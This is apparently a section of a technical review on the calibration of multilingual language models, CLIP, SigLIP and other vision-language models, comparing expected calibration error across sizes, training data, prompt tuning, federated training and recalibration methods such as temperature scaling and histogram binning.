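Testing a model in a language absent from its fine-tuning data introduces another kind of shift. An advantage of this test is that researchers can translate the questions and keep their content the same. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five multilingual models, most of them much smaller than current language models, on the English questions in SQuAD. They then tested the models on XQuAD, which contains one set of questions in 12 languages.

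On average, the models answered 67.5% of the English questions exactly right and had an ECE of 7.3%. In the other languages, ECE averaged 18%, ranging from 14.0% in Spanish and Chinese to 21.3% in Hindi. ECE tended to be higher in languages whose grammar differs more from English and in languages that made up less of a model's pretraining text. Calibration may therefore depend on how closely the test data resemble the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning data.

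#### XLM-R and mT5

Calibration worsens with model size in Yang and colleagues' results for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, although they conclude that it improves with size. Each cell in the table gives the share of exact answers, then ECE.

| Model | XQuAD (12 languages) | TyDiQA (9 languages) | MLQA (7 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 54.9%, 12.4% | 50.0%, 14.8% | 39.0%, 25.0% |
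| XLM-R large | 56.0%, 21.6% | 56.9%, 20.3% | 43.9%, 26.9% |

The large version was more accurate on all three datasets but had a higher ECE on each. The conclusion does hold for mT5, a multilingual version of T5, on MLQA, where ECE fell from 33.8% in the small version (300 million parameters) to 29.7% in the base version (580 million) and 27.4% in the large version (1.2 billion).

XLM-R is an important exception because most of these questions are in languages absent from the model's fine-tuning data, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the large version should be better calibrated on such data. On TyDiQA, which also comes from a different source than SQuAD, the large version's accuracy was about 7 points higher than the base version's, but its ECE was also 5.5 points higher. If both versions were overconfident throughout, the large version's average confidence was about 12 points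 higher.

The fine-tuning settings may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues seem to have used one learning rate for all these models, and a rate that suits the base version may be too high for the large one. Xiao and colleagues instead tuned the rate for each model and dataset. Much of XLM-R's error may also be general overconfidence, since a temperature fitted on English questions reduced the base version's ECE on XQuAD from 12.4% to 4.2%. The same correction might shrink the gap between the two sizes.

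#### Changing the language of the training data

The clearest evidence that resemblance to the training data matters comes from an experiment that kept the model's size fixed. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, on two sets of 59,574 questions, one entirely in English and the other in a mixture of English and five other languages. They then tested both versions on XQuAD.

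| Fine-tuning data | ECE, average of 12 languages | ECE, English only |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 12.2% | 3.7% |
| Six languages | 5.6% | 10.5% |

The mixture more than halved the average ECE but nearly tripled ECE in English. A researcher who tested only in English would therefore choose the first model, even though the second has a lower average ECE across all 12 languages. Part of the average improvement came from languages absent from the mixture, such as Russian, Romanian and Turkish, so the test language does not have to match a training language exactly.

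The benefit varied by model family. In the same comparison, XLM-R's average ECE fell from 11.8% to 7.0%, while mT5's fell only from 23.3% to 21.0%. The two models that select the answer from the text had much larger proportional reductions than mT5, which generates its answer.

Newer language models still have a large calibration gap between English and other languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested six model families on questions in more than 100 languages. Meta's LLaMA-3 had an average ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the other languages.

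## Calibration of CLIP and other vision-language models

When CLIP is used zero-shot, it has no small labelled dataset to overfit, as a fine-tuned language model does. But its confidence depends on a temperature set during pretraining, before anyone has chosen the classes. Its calibration on a new task therefore depends largely on how well that temperature suits the task.

### How CLIP computes a confidence

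CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for a caption. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP measures how closely each text matches the picture by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It multiplies each similarity by a fixed number and applies softmax to the results. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give the score for class c as:

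score(c) = 100 × cos(image vector, text vector for class c)

Suppose a picture has these similarities to three classes.

| Class | Similarity | Score | Confidence | Confidence at a temperature of 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 28 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Fox | 0.25 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 0.22 | 22 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, so without the multiplier each class would get a probability of about a third. With the multiplier of 100, a difference of 0.03 makes "cat" 20 times as probable as "fox". Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.55 is the same as reducing the multiplier to about 65.

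CLIP learns the multiplier along with its other parameters in pretraining, where the task is to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of 32,768. OpenAI capped the multiplier at 100 to keep training stable, and its released models use that value, so 100 may not be the best value even for the pretraining task.

In pretraining, CLIP compares captions drawn at random from the web, which usually describe quite different things. A new set of classes may require it to tell a husky from a malamute, and a class name carries less information than a full caption. The number of classes also affects confidence directly. If the user adds 997 classes to the example, each with a similarity of 0.20, the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.72, even though the picture and the word "cat" haven't changed. Accuracy tends to fall with more classes too, but pretraining doesn't ensure that accuracy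 and confidence fall by the same amount.

### The dispute over zero-shot CLIP

Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but Levine and colleagues called it generally miscalibrated. Levine and colleagues tested nine models with CLIP's design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a collection of scenes in 397 classes. The table gives the average ECE without correction, with a temperature fitted once on ImageNet, and with a temperature fitted separately on each test dataset.

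| Image encoder | Pretraining pairs | No correction | ImageNet temperature | Temperature for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
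| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 3.7% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC, 15 million | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M, 12 million | 26.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

Developers other than OpenAI had trained all of these models on public collections of images and captions, of which LAION is the largest. The two sides of the dispute had therefore tested different models.

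*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it, such as sketches and artistic renditions. The CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data and those trained on LAION tended to form separate clusters. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Some models trained on subsets of LAION had similar accuracy but different calibration. Tu and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding of good calibration applied mainly to models trained on OpenAI's data.

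*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) extended this work to 84 zero-shot models. Two of them used the same ViT-B/16 encoder and were each pretrained on 400 million pairs. OpenAI's model had an accuracy of 59% and an ECE of 5%, while the LAION model had an accuracy of 61% and an ECE of 13%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 6% for OpenAI's model and 5% for the LAION model. The difference in calibration between the two datasets was therefore almost entirely due to average confidence, which a better multiplier would have corrected.

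It is unclear why models trained on LAION are more overconfident than those trained on OpenAI's data. OpenAI has not released its dataset, so other researchers cannot vary its contents and retrain the model.

### Encoder size, patch size and pretraining data

The extended study by Tu and colleagues includes a base encoder and a large encoder for each of five training datasets. MetaCLIP and DFN are datasets that their developers filtered for quality. The accuracies are averages over ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, and the ECE values appear to be averages over much the same test sets. Each ECE cell gives the values before and after temperature scaling.

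| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 59% | 5%, 6% | 72% | 6%, 5% |
| LAION, 400 million | 61% | 13%, 5% | 68% | 17%, 6% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | 67% | 9%, 8% | 76% | 9%, 6% |
| LAION, 2 billion | 64% | 13%, 5% | 72% | 11%, 4% |
| DFN, 2 billion | 70% | 12%, 7% | 78% | 7%, 4% |

Before scaling, the large encoder was worse calibrated on two of the datasets, better on two and level on one. The two on which it was clearly better each have 2 billion image-text pairs. Levine and colleagues' table shows the same pattern for LAION: moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised ECE slightly with 400 million pairs and lowered it with 2 billion. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two studies used different test images, although they probably tested many of the same released models.

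If overfitting is the cause, a larger network should need more data to stay calibrated. In Levine and colleagues' tests, ViT-H/14 had a slightly higher ECE than the smaller ViT-L/14 (3.7% against 3.2%) with the same 2 billion pairs. But the evidence covers only a handful of models, and developers may also have trained for longer on the larger datasets.

After scaling, the large encoder's ECE was one to three percentage points lower on four of the five datasets. The large encoder was also 7 to 13 points more accurate, so either its size or its higher accuracy could explain the lower ECE.

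Changing the patch size barely changes the number of parameters. ViT-B/32 cuts an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. ViT-B/16 uses squares of 16 by 16, so it processes four times as many patches and captures finer detail. In Levine and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/32 had the lower ECE on both LAION datasets before temperature scaling. With a temperature fitted on each test dataset, it was worse on one LAION dataset and marginally better on the other. Smaller patches seem to have made these models more confident without making their confidence less informative.

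The high ECE of the two ResNet-50 models, near 27%, probably comes from their small pretraining sets (12 and 15 million pairs) rather than their convolutional encoders. OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, had an ECE of 8% in the extended study by Tu and colleagues, though on different test images. ConvNeXt, another convolutional encoder, had almost the same ECE as ViT-B/16 when both were trained on 2 billion LAION pairs (12% against 13% before scaling, and 5% for both afterwards).

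Filtering the pretraining data improved accuracy more reliably than calibration. Using an existing CLIP model to discard poor image-text pairs from the CommonPool collection raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 43% to 53%, but also raised its ECE from 6% to 11%. For ViT-L/14, trained on a larger version of the collection, filtering raised accuracy from 72% to 75% and ECE from 3% to 8%. Temperature scaling again removed most of the difference, leaving the filtered and unfiltered models within one point of each other in ECE.

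### One temperature for many tasks

Temperature scaling normally needs labelled examples of the task, which zero-shot models are meant to do without. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature once for each model, on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of {}", and reused it for every other dataset. This lowered the average ECE of all nine models. The best temperature was nearly the same across prompts and datasets but varied with the encoder and the pretraining data. It was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, and since both values are above 1, both models were overconfident.

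With the shared temperature, the transformer models had an ECE of 1.4% to 3.1%, whereas a temperature fitted on the test dataset would have brought most of them to 1% or less. The gap was larger for the ResNets, which had an ECE of 6% to 8% instead of about 3%. The ideal temperature is therefore similar enough across datasets for a shared one to be useful, though it still shifts somewhat with new classes.

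Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested how well a temperature fitted on one set of labels transfers to another, using 35 vision-language models. A temperature fitted on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 greatly reduced ECE on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Temperatures also transferred between broad categories such as "bag" and narrow ones such as "backpack", in both directions, though they worked slightly less well than temperatures fitted at the level being tested.

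With this method, ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images, even in a task with 1,000 classes, most of which had no image in the sample. So few images were enough because the method estimates only one number from them. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000 images.

The temperatures could also be fitted on generated images. Tu and colleagues asked GPT-3 to describe each class, then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce one picture per class from the descriptions. They tested the resulting temperatures on sketches from four groups of ImageNet classes, and average ECE fell from 17% to 7%. The improvement was uneven, and ECE for one group, made up of living things, was still large at 12%, down from 22%.

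#### Comparison with ImageNet classifiers

Before temperature scaling, some ImageNet classifiers were better calibrated than the vision-language models in this study. Scaling lowered the average ECE of the vision-language models to 5% but raised that of the ImageNet classifiers to 15%. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet should not make a classifier's calibration much worse on other ImageNet photographs, so the rise must come mainly from the shifted test sets.

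The classifiers' training on ImageNet may explain much of the gap. They make many more mistakes on sketches than on ImageNet images, so a temperature fitted to ImageNet is too low for sketches. Zero-shot CLIP had not been trained on either dataset, so its behaviour on ImageNet better predicted its behaviour elsewhere. If so, CLIP's advantage comes as much from being used zero-shot as from its architecture or size.

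#### The wording of the prompt

The choice of prompt had little effect on calibration. Tu and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with a single prompt, OpenAI's set of 80, and several sets written by language models. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 60% and ECE from 5% to 7%. After temperature scaling, ECE was 6% with every set. Their earlier paper reported lower calibration error with a single prompt than with the full set of 80, but in the extended study the two errors were the same when rounded to the nearest percentage point, so any benefit must be small.

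### SigLIP and other training methods

CLIP is trained with softmax, so raising the probability of one caption lowers that of the others. SigLIP, a model from Google, is trained with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), which treats each pairing of an image with a caption as a separate yes-or-no question. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and −3, the sigmoid gives them match probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05. These add up to 1.66, and they don't have to add up to 1 because an image can fit more than one description, or none.

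These numbers differ from a classifier's confidences, which assume that exactly one class is right. Softmax converts the same scores to 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. This conversion is correct if exactly one class is right and the three matches are otherwise independent, because the odds of each match are e raised to its score. But real classes are seldom independent. For example, a picture that looks like a husky also looks like a malamute, and SigLIP was not trained to divide its confidence between them.

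Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, argue that this makes SigLIP harder to calibrate. They describe its scores as flatter than CLIP's and say that a single temperature helps it less. Their experiments are poor evidence for the claim, because they used only 285 photographs of people sitting, standing and walking or running, and they give no ECE values. SigLIP also failed at the task itself, with zero-shot accuracy between 31% and 37% on the three postures, close to guessing.

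In larger tests from the extended study by Tu and colleagues, however, temperature scaling improved calibration more for the large SigLIP than for the large CLIP.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75% | 7% | 4% |
| BLIP-2 | 53% | 14% | 8% |
| ViTamin-L | 79% | 21% | 17% |

The paper describes SigLIP as weak on calibration in one place and as having low calibration error in another. Both descriptions overstate the difference between SigLIP and CLIP, which is one point in CLIP's favour before scaling and one point in SigLIP's favour after it.

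ViTamin, a newer family of encoders, is a clearer exception. Its large version was the most accurate model in the table and by far the worst calibrated, and temperature scaling removed only a fifth of its calibration error. Its base version was even worse calibrated, with an ECE of 37% before scaling. The base and large versions of SigLIP had similar ECEs (8% and 7%). As with image classifiers, model family affected calibration much more than the choice between the base and large versions of CLIP or SigLIP.

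### Fine-tuning the whole image encoder

Developers often fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet to make it more accurate. The two papers by Tu, Deng and Gedeon appear to disagree about how this affects calibration. *A Closer Look* reports that fine-tuned models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, while *Toward a Holistic Evaluation* reports that fine-tuning raised calibration error on every test set.

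The wording in the earlier paper is probably a slip. The sentence appears under a heading that calls the result a trade-off between calibration and classification, and there would be no trade-off if both had improved. The same paragraph separately notes that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, which would hardly need saying if lower error were the general rule. The later paper, which extends the same experiments, explicitly reports the opposite result and repeats it in its summary. Both papers present the comparison as scatter plots, without the exact figures needed to show how large the effect is.

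The fine-tuning method also affects calibration. Tu and colleagues found that LP-FT and WiSE-FT raised ECE slightly, and that temperature scaling corrected the increase. LP-FT trains a new classifier on top of CLIP before it adjusts the encoder, while WiSE-FT averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. A third method, FLYP, keeps CLIP's original way of training and matches images to captions made from the class names. It improved accuracy but left the models overconfident even after temperature scaling, so staying close to the pretraining method was evidently not enough to preserve calibration.

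### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning changes far less of the model. The developer trains vectors to replace the words "a photo of a" that would otherwise come before each class name. CoOp, the best-known version, keeps both encoders frozen and trains only a few thousand parameters. Training typically uses 16 labelled images per class.

Researchers usually tune the prompt on half the classes in a dataset and test it on both halves, since the same learned words can precede any class name. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) did this in *M-PFT* for nine prompt-tuning methods on ten datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft and food. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then ECE.

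| Model | Method | Classes used in tuning | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Zero-shot | 69.2%, 3.8% | 74.9%, 4.7% |
| CLIP | CoOp | 81.5%, 6.8% | 69.3%, 12.6% |
| CLIP | KgCoOp | 81.7%, 6.4% | 74.1%, 3.9% |
| CLIP | MMRL | 86.4%, 2.7% | 76.9%, 3.7% |
| SigLIP | Zero-shot | 77.7%, 4.6% | 81.7%, 3.2% |
| SigLIP | CoOp | 85.3%, 2.5% | 76.2%, 6.9% |
| SigLIP | KgCoOp | 86.0%, 3.3% | 79.5%, 3.5% |
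| SigLIP | MMRL | 88.5%, 1.6% | 82.3%, 3.7% |

CoOp nearly tripled CLIP's ECE on new classes and more than doubled SigLIP's. It also lowered both models' accuracy on those classes by more than five points. KgCoOp, which also tunes the prompt but penalizes it for moving far from a handwritten one, avoided almost all of both effects.

The tuned models were typically overconfident on new classes but underconfident on the classes used in tuning. The underconfidence is unexpected, because overfitting a small labelled dataset should produce overconfidence on familiar classes, as it does in fine-tuned language models. Sixteen images per class seems few enough for CoOp to overfit, but it may have too few trainable parameters to fit them that closely.

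Tu and colleagues found that CoOp kept CLIP well calibrated when they tuned and tested it on ImageNet's classes. They didn't test it on new class names, which may explain why their finding seems to contradict these results.

#### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, trace both errors to the gap between the two highest class scores. Tuning leaves this gap too small for the model's accuracy on familiar classes, so the model is underconfident there, but makes it too large on new classes, so the model is overconfident.

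Ahamed and colleagues give a geometric account of the small gaps. All the vectors have length 1, so the difference between two class scores can never exceed the multiplier times the distance between the two text vectors:

score gap ≤ 2 × multiplier × sin(angle / 2)

If tuning moves two classes' text vectors closer together, the largest possible gap between their scores shrinks, and the model cannot be very confident in either class. With a multiplier of 100 and an angle of one degree, the gap is at most 1.7, which limits confidence to 0.85 when there are only two classes. At ten degrees the gap can reach 17, which allows near certainty. The formula therefore explains underconfidence only where text vectors have become almost identical. Ahamed and colleagues found only a weak correlation across datasets between the angles and ECE on familiar classes.

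Their experiments are stronger evidence for the account than the formula is. They added two terms to the training loss of MaPLe, a method that tunes prompts for both encoders. One term pushes the text vectors of different classes apart, and the other keeps each vector near its original position.

| Training loss | ECE, classes used in tuning | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3% | 6.2% |
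| Pushing classes apart | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Staying near the original vectors | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Both | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Each term mainly improved calibration on the kind of class it was meant to help, and pushing classes apart made calibration slightly worse on new classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues saw the same side effect with a similar term. When the top answer is wrong, widening its lead over the other answers makes the model more confident in the mistake.

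CoOp is overconfident on new classes with more than one encoder. Ahamed and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4% on these classes with a ResNet-50 and 10.1% with ViT-B/32. The ECE also grew with the number of labelled images per training class. Correcting the temperature after tuning worked only in part. One such method, DAC, adjusts the temperature for each new class according to how its text vector relates to the others. It cut CoOp's ECE on new classes from 12.6% to 7.1%, but raised MMRL's from 3.7% to 5.0%.

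#### Training on scattered data

In federated learning, many organizations or devices each train a model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, which averages them. Hospitals might use it to avoid sharing patients' scans. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, divided CIFAR-100 unevenly among 100 simulated participants. CoOp's ECE rose from 1.9% in ordinary training to 9.3% in federated training, and its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.4%.

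Adapting the encoders with LoRA, which trains a small correction to frozen weights, gave better results than tuning the prompt, reaching 83.7% accuracy and an ECE of 6.7% in the same federated setting. But VeRA, a related method with fewer trainable parameters, had an ECE of 10.6%, higher than CoOp's. This is some evidence against the idea that fewer trainable parameters mean better calibration.

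Some of the fivefold increase in ECE on CIFAR-100 from ordinary to federated training may be an effect of measurement. Singha and colleagues computed ECE separately for each participant and averaged the results. If they also divided CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images among the participants, each ECE was computed from about 100 images, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of several percentage points. In another of their tests, with only two participants for each type of image, CoOp's federated ECE was 2.9%, but that test used easier datasets, so the comparison is inconclusive.

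### Models that answer questions about images

Most current vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, which receives the image and the user's question and writes an answer. Researchers obtain these models' confidence in the same ways as for language models, without using CLIP's multiplier. Nearly all of these models have had post-training.

Few clean comparisons across sizes exist. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, and SmolVLM2, with 500 million, on 2,000 questions about photographs. The larger model had an ECE of 44.3% and the smaller one 22.8%. The larger model's average confidence was 99.9%, and all its answers fell in the top confidence group, but only 55.6% were right.

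The two models differ in architecture and numerical precision (how coarsely their weights are stored) as well as in size. According to the paper, its design cannot separate these influences, so the larger model's worse calibration may not be due to size alone. Instruction tuning may also have concentrated Qwen's probabilities on a single short answer.

*GenRecal* (2025) describes a way of training a small vision-language model to imitate a larger "teacher", which brought the small model's calibration close to the teacher's. On four sets of questions, including mathematics problems and diagrams, the teacher had an ECE of 11% and an average confidence of 55% in its wrong answers. A small model trained only on example answers had an ECE of 21% and an average confidence of 71% in its wrong answers, while one trained with the new method had 13% and 58%. The new method also reduced the small model's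 wrong answers from 520 to 360, compared with the teacher's 340, so part of the improvement in ECE may come from making fewer mistakes.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, InternVL3 with 9 billion, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they usually became more accurate, but the probability of the final answer became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Larger models had this problem too. The paper mainly measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, not ECE.

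This seems to happen because the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it. In one case, a model misread a length of 2 inches as 3. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the reasoning approached it, and ended higher than when the model answered directly. By then, the probability mainly reflected whether "3" followed from the preceding text rather than whether the model had read the picture correctly. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the length of the reasoning does not explain the increase.

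The effect was stronger in a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same trend as the smaller ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable, and reasoning often made it more so, because a model that has misread an ambiguous picture may read it differently on the next attempt.

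## T5, RoBERTa and CLIP before and after recalibration

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) measures the calibration of T5, RoBERTa and CLIP with one procedure and corrects each model's confidence in several ways. Separate studies can't show which model is best calibrated, because ECE depends on the test data and on how researchers group the predictions. If a simple correction removes the differences between the models, they differed only in how overconfident or underconfident they were overall.

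The researchers tested OpenAI's CLIP zero-shot on three image datasets. They tested two sizes each of T5 and RoBERTa on four text datasets, using models fine-tuned with a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2023. In Amazon Fine Foods and DynaSent, texts are labeled positive, neutral or negative. MNLI is an inference task, and Yahoo Answers has questions labeled with one of ten topics. The researchers randomly split the held-out data into one part for fitting the corrections and another for testing, and averaged the results over five splits. The models stayed the same across splits, so the averages do not show how much ECE would vary between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

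The table gives ECE before any correction, averaged over the two sizes of each model.

| Dataset | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| DynaSent | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| MNLI | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 7.8% | 19.6% |

RoBERTa had a higher ECE than T5 on all four datasets, by about 2 points on two of them and 12 on Yahoo Answers. CLIP's average ECE was 5.0% on CIFAR-10, 10.4% on CIFAR-100 and 2.0% on ImageNet. These figures are weak evidence of how CLIP compares with the text models, because the tasks are so different.

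### Base and large versions before correction

The paper's appendix lists each model separately and labels the smaller ones just T5 and RoBERTa, which presumably means the base versions. Each cell below gives the base version's value, then the large version's.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | T5 | 89.8%, 91.6% | 95.0%, 97.3% | 5.2%, 5.8% |
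| Amazon Fine Foods | RoBERTa | 90.0%, 91.4% | 97.8%, 98.2% | 7.9%, 6.8% |
| DynaSent | T5 | 78.8%, 82.2% | 86.8%, 91.8% | 8.0%, 9.7% |
| DynaSent | RoBERTa | 77.7%, 81.2% | 95.1%, 96.0% | 17.4%, 14.9% |
| MNLI | T5 | 88.4%, 90.1% | 94.8%, 97.6% | 6.5%, 7.6% |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 86.4%, 88.9% | 96.7%, 97.1% | 10.3%, 8.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | T5 | 75.3%, 75.6% | 82.0%, 84.6% | 6.6%, 9.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | RoBERTa | 72.4%, 72.8% | 91.9%, 92.5% | 19.5%, 19.7% |

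T5-large had a higher ECE than T5-base on every dataset. By contrast, RoBERTa-large had a lower ECE than RoBERTa-base on three datasets and almost the same ECE on Yahoo Answers.

The confidence column suggests why. In every case, ECE is almost exactly the average confidence minus the accuracy, so these models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. RoBERTa-base was already so confident that RoBERTa-large could not be much more confident, and on three datasets accuracy rose by more than confidence. T5-base was less confident, so confidence could increase further with size, and it rose by more than accuracy in T5-large. This fits Carrell and colleagues' account, in which ECE stops rising once a network is close to fully confident in all its predictions.

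How a model is fine-tuned probably matters too. Xiao and colleagues stopped training early and tuned the learning rate for each model, and they found that large versions tended to be slightly worse calibrated than base versions on MNLI. Here, the large version of RoBERTa is better calibrated than the base version.

### Calibrating one yes-or-no question

Gupta and Ramdas (2021) pointed out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that testing calibration requires only the model's confidence in its chosen answer and whether that answer was right. Most correction methods nevertheless use the probabilities of all the labels. Le Coz and colleagues keep only the chosen label's probability and calibrate it as the answer to a single yes-or-no question, "Is the prediction correct?", an approach they call Top-versus-All.

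For temperature scaling, the change affects only the loss minimized during fitting. If the model's answer is right, the loss is still −log(confidence). If the answer is wrong, the loss is −log(1 − confidence) instead of depending on the probability of the correct label, so it falls only if the model becomes less confident in its mistake.

The usual loss can fall even when the model becomes more confident in a wrong label. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels assigns 50% probability to a wrong label, 35% to the correct one, and spreads the remaining 15% evenly over the other 998. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9.

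| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, chosen by the model | 50% | 56% |
| Correct label | 35% | 37% |
| The other 998 labels together | 15% | 7% |
| Usual loss | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Yes-or-no loss | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Lowering the temperature takes probability away from the many unlikely labels. The correct label gains some of it, so the usual loss improves, but the wrong label gains more.

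Something similar seems to have happened with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, which has 10,450 classes. The model was right 19.2% of the time and had an average confidence of 21.4%. Ordinary temperature scaling raised its average confidence to 25.5% and its ECE from 6.3% to 8.9%. With the yes-or-no loss, its average confidence was 21.9% and its ECE was 6.6%.

Le Coz and colleagues also claim to prove that the new loss changes the temperature more strongly whenever a wrong answer has more than 50% confidence. This can't be true in general, because the two losses are identical when there are only two labels. The derivation treats an inequality between a positive and a negative number as a comparison of their absolute values. The benefit instead seems to depend on having many unlikely labels, which fits the experimental results. On ImageNet, the new loss lowered the average ECE of ConvNeXt models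 after temperature scaling from 3.7% to 2.3%, but it made almost no difference on the three-label text tasks.

### What temperature scaling left uncorrected

The next table gives ECE after ordinary temperature scaling and then after histogram binning, a more flexible method.

| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 1.2%, 0.2% | 1.0%, 0.1% | 2.3%, 0.2% | 2.5%, 0.2% |
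| DynaSent | 1.2%, 1.3% | 3.2%, 0.9% | 13.2%, 1.1% | 10.9%, 0.8% |
| MNLI | 1.2%, 0.5% | 4.5%, 0.4% | 6.5%, 0.6% | 4.9%, 0.6% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.7%, 0.7% | 1.5%, 0.7% | 12.0%, 0.6% | 12.8%, 0.6% |

Temperature scaling worked well for T5-base but left RoBERTa with an average ECE of about 12% on DynaSent and Yahoo Answers. Unlike T5's miscalibration, much of RoBERTa's seems not to have been a consistent bias in confidence.

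The paper's figures point to a different explanation. After temperature scaling, RoBERTa-base had an average confidence of 84.4% on Yahoo Answers and an accuracy of 72.4%. The difference equals its ECE of 12.0%, so the model was still overconfident at practically every confidence level, which is an error that a higher temperature corrects.

The formula for the yes-or-no loss makes the problem clearer. For each prediction, the slope of the loss as the temperature rises is

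slope = w × (outcome − confidence),

where w is a positive number and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If accuracy is below confidence at every level, the slopes should be negative on average, which means that raising the temperature further would reduce the loss. Yet RoBERTa-base's ECE on Yahoo Answers was also 12.0% when the researchers used this loss.

The fitting procedure therefore probably stopped before it reached the best temperature. This would also explain why two different losses gave RoBERTa-base the same ECE on DynaSent, 13.2%. Desai and Durrett, who also fine-tuned RoBERTa, reduced its in-domain ECE to about 1% with temperature scaling, so the 12% is weak evidence that RoBERTa's miscalibration is harder to correct than T5's. RoBERTa was initially more overconfident and needed a larger correction, so a fit that stopped early would have left it further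 from calibrated.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into groups by confidence, then replaces every confidence in a group with that group's accuracy. If answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1 are right 78% of the time, the method assigns 0.78 to every later answer in that range. Le Coz and colleagues used ten groups.

Binning with many labels usually fits a separate correction for each label. On ImageNet, that leaves only 25 positive examples per class out of 25,000 held-out images. Separate corrections can also change the model's answers, and they lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 76.0% to 73.1%. Asking only whether the model's answer is right allows a single correction to use all 25,000 images, without changing the answers. A model with 80% accuracy then supplies 20,000 right answers and 5,000 wrong ones.

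In this form, binning brought the ECE of most models below 1%, however high it had been. The worst calibrated of the 26 ImageNet models was a ResNet-50 that was right on 80.8% of images but had an average confidence of 39.7%. Binning reduced its ECE from 41% to 0.5%.

The differences in ECE that remain after recalibration are too small to interpret. With ten equal groups and 25,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time in every group would have an ECE of about 0.6% by chance. On the text datasets, the base and large versions differed by at most half a percentage point after recalibration.

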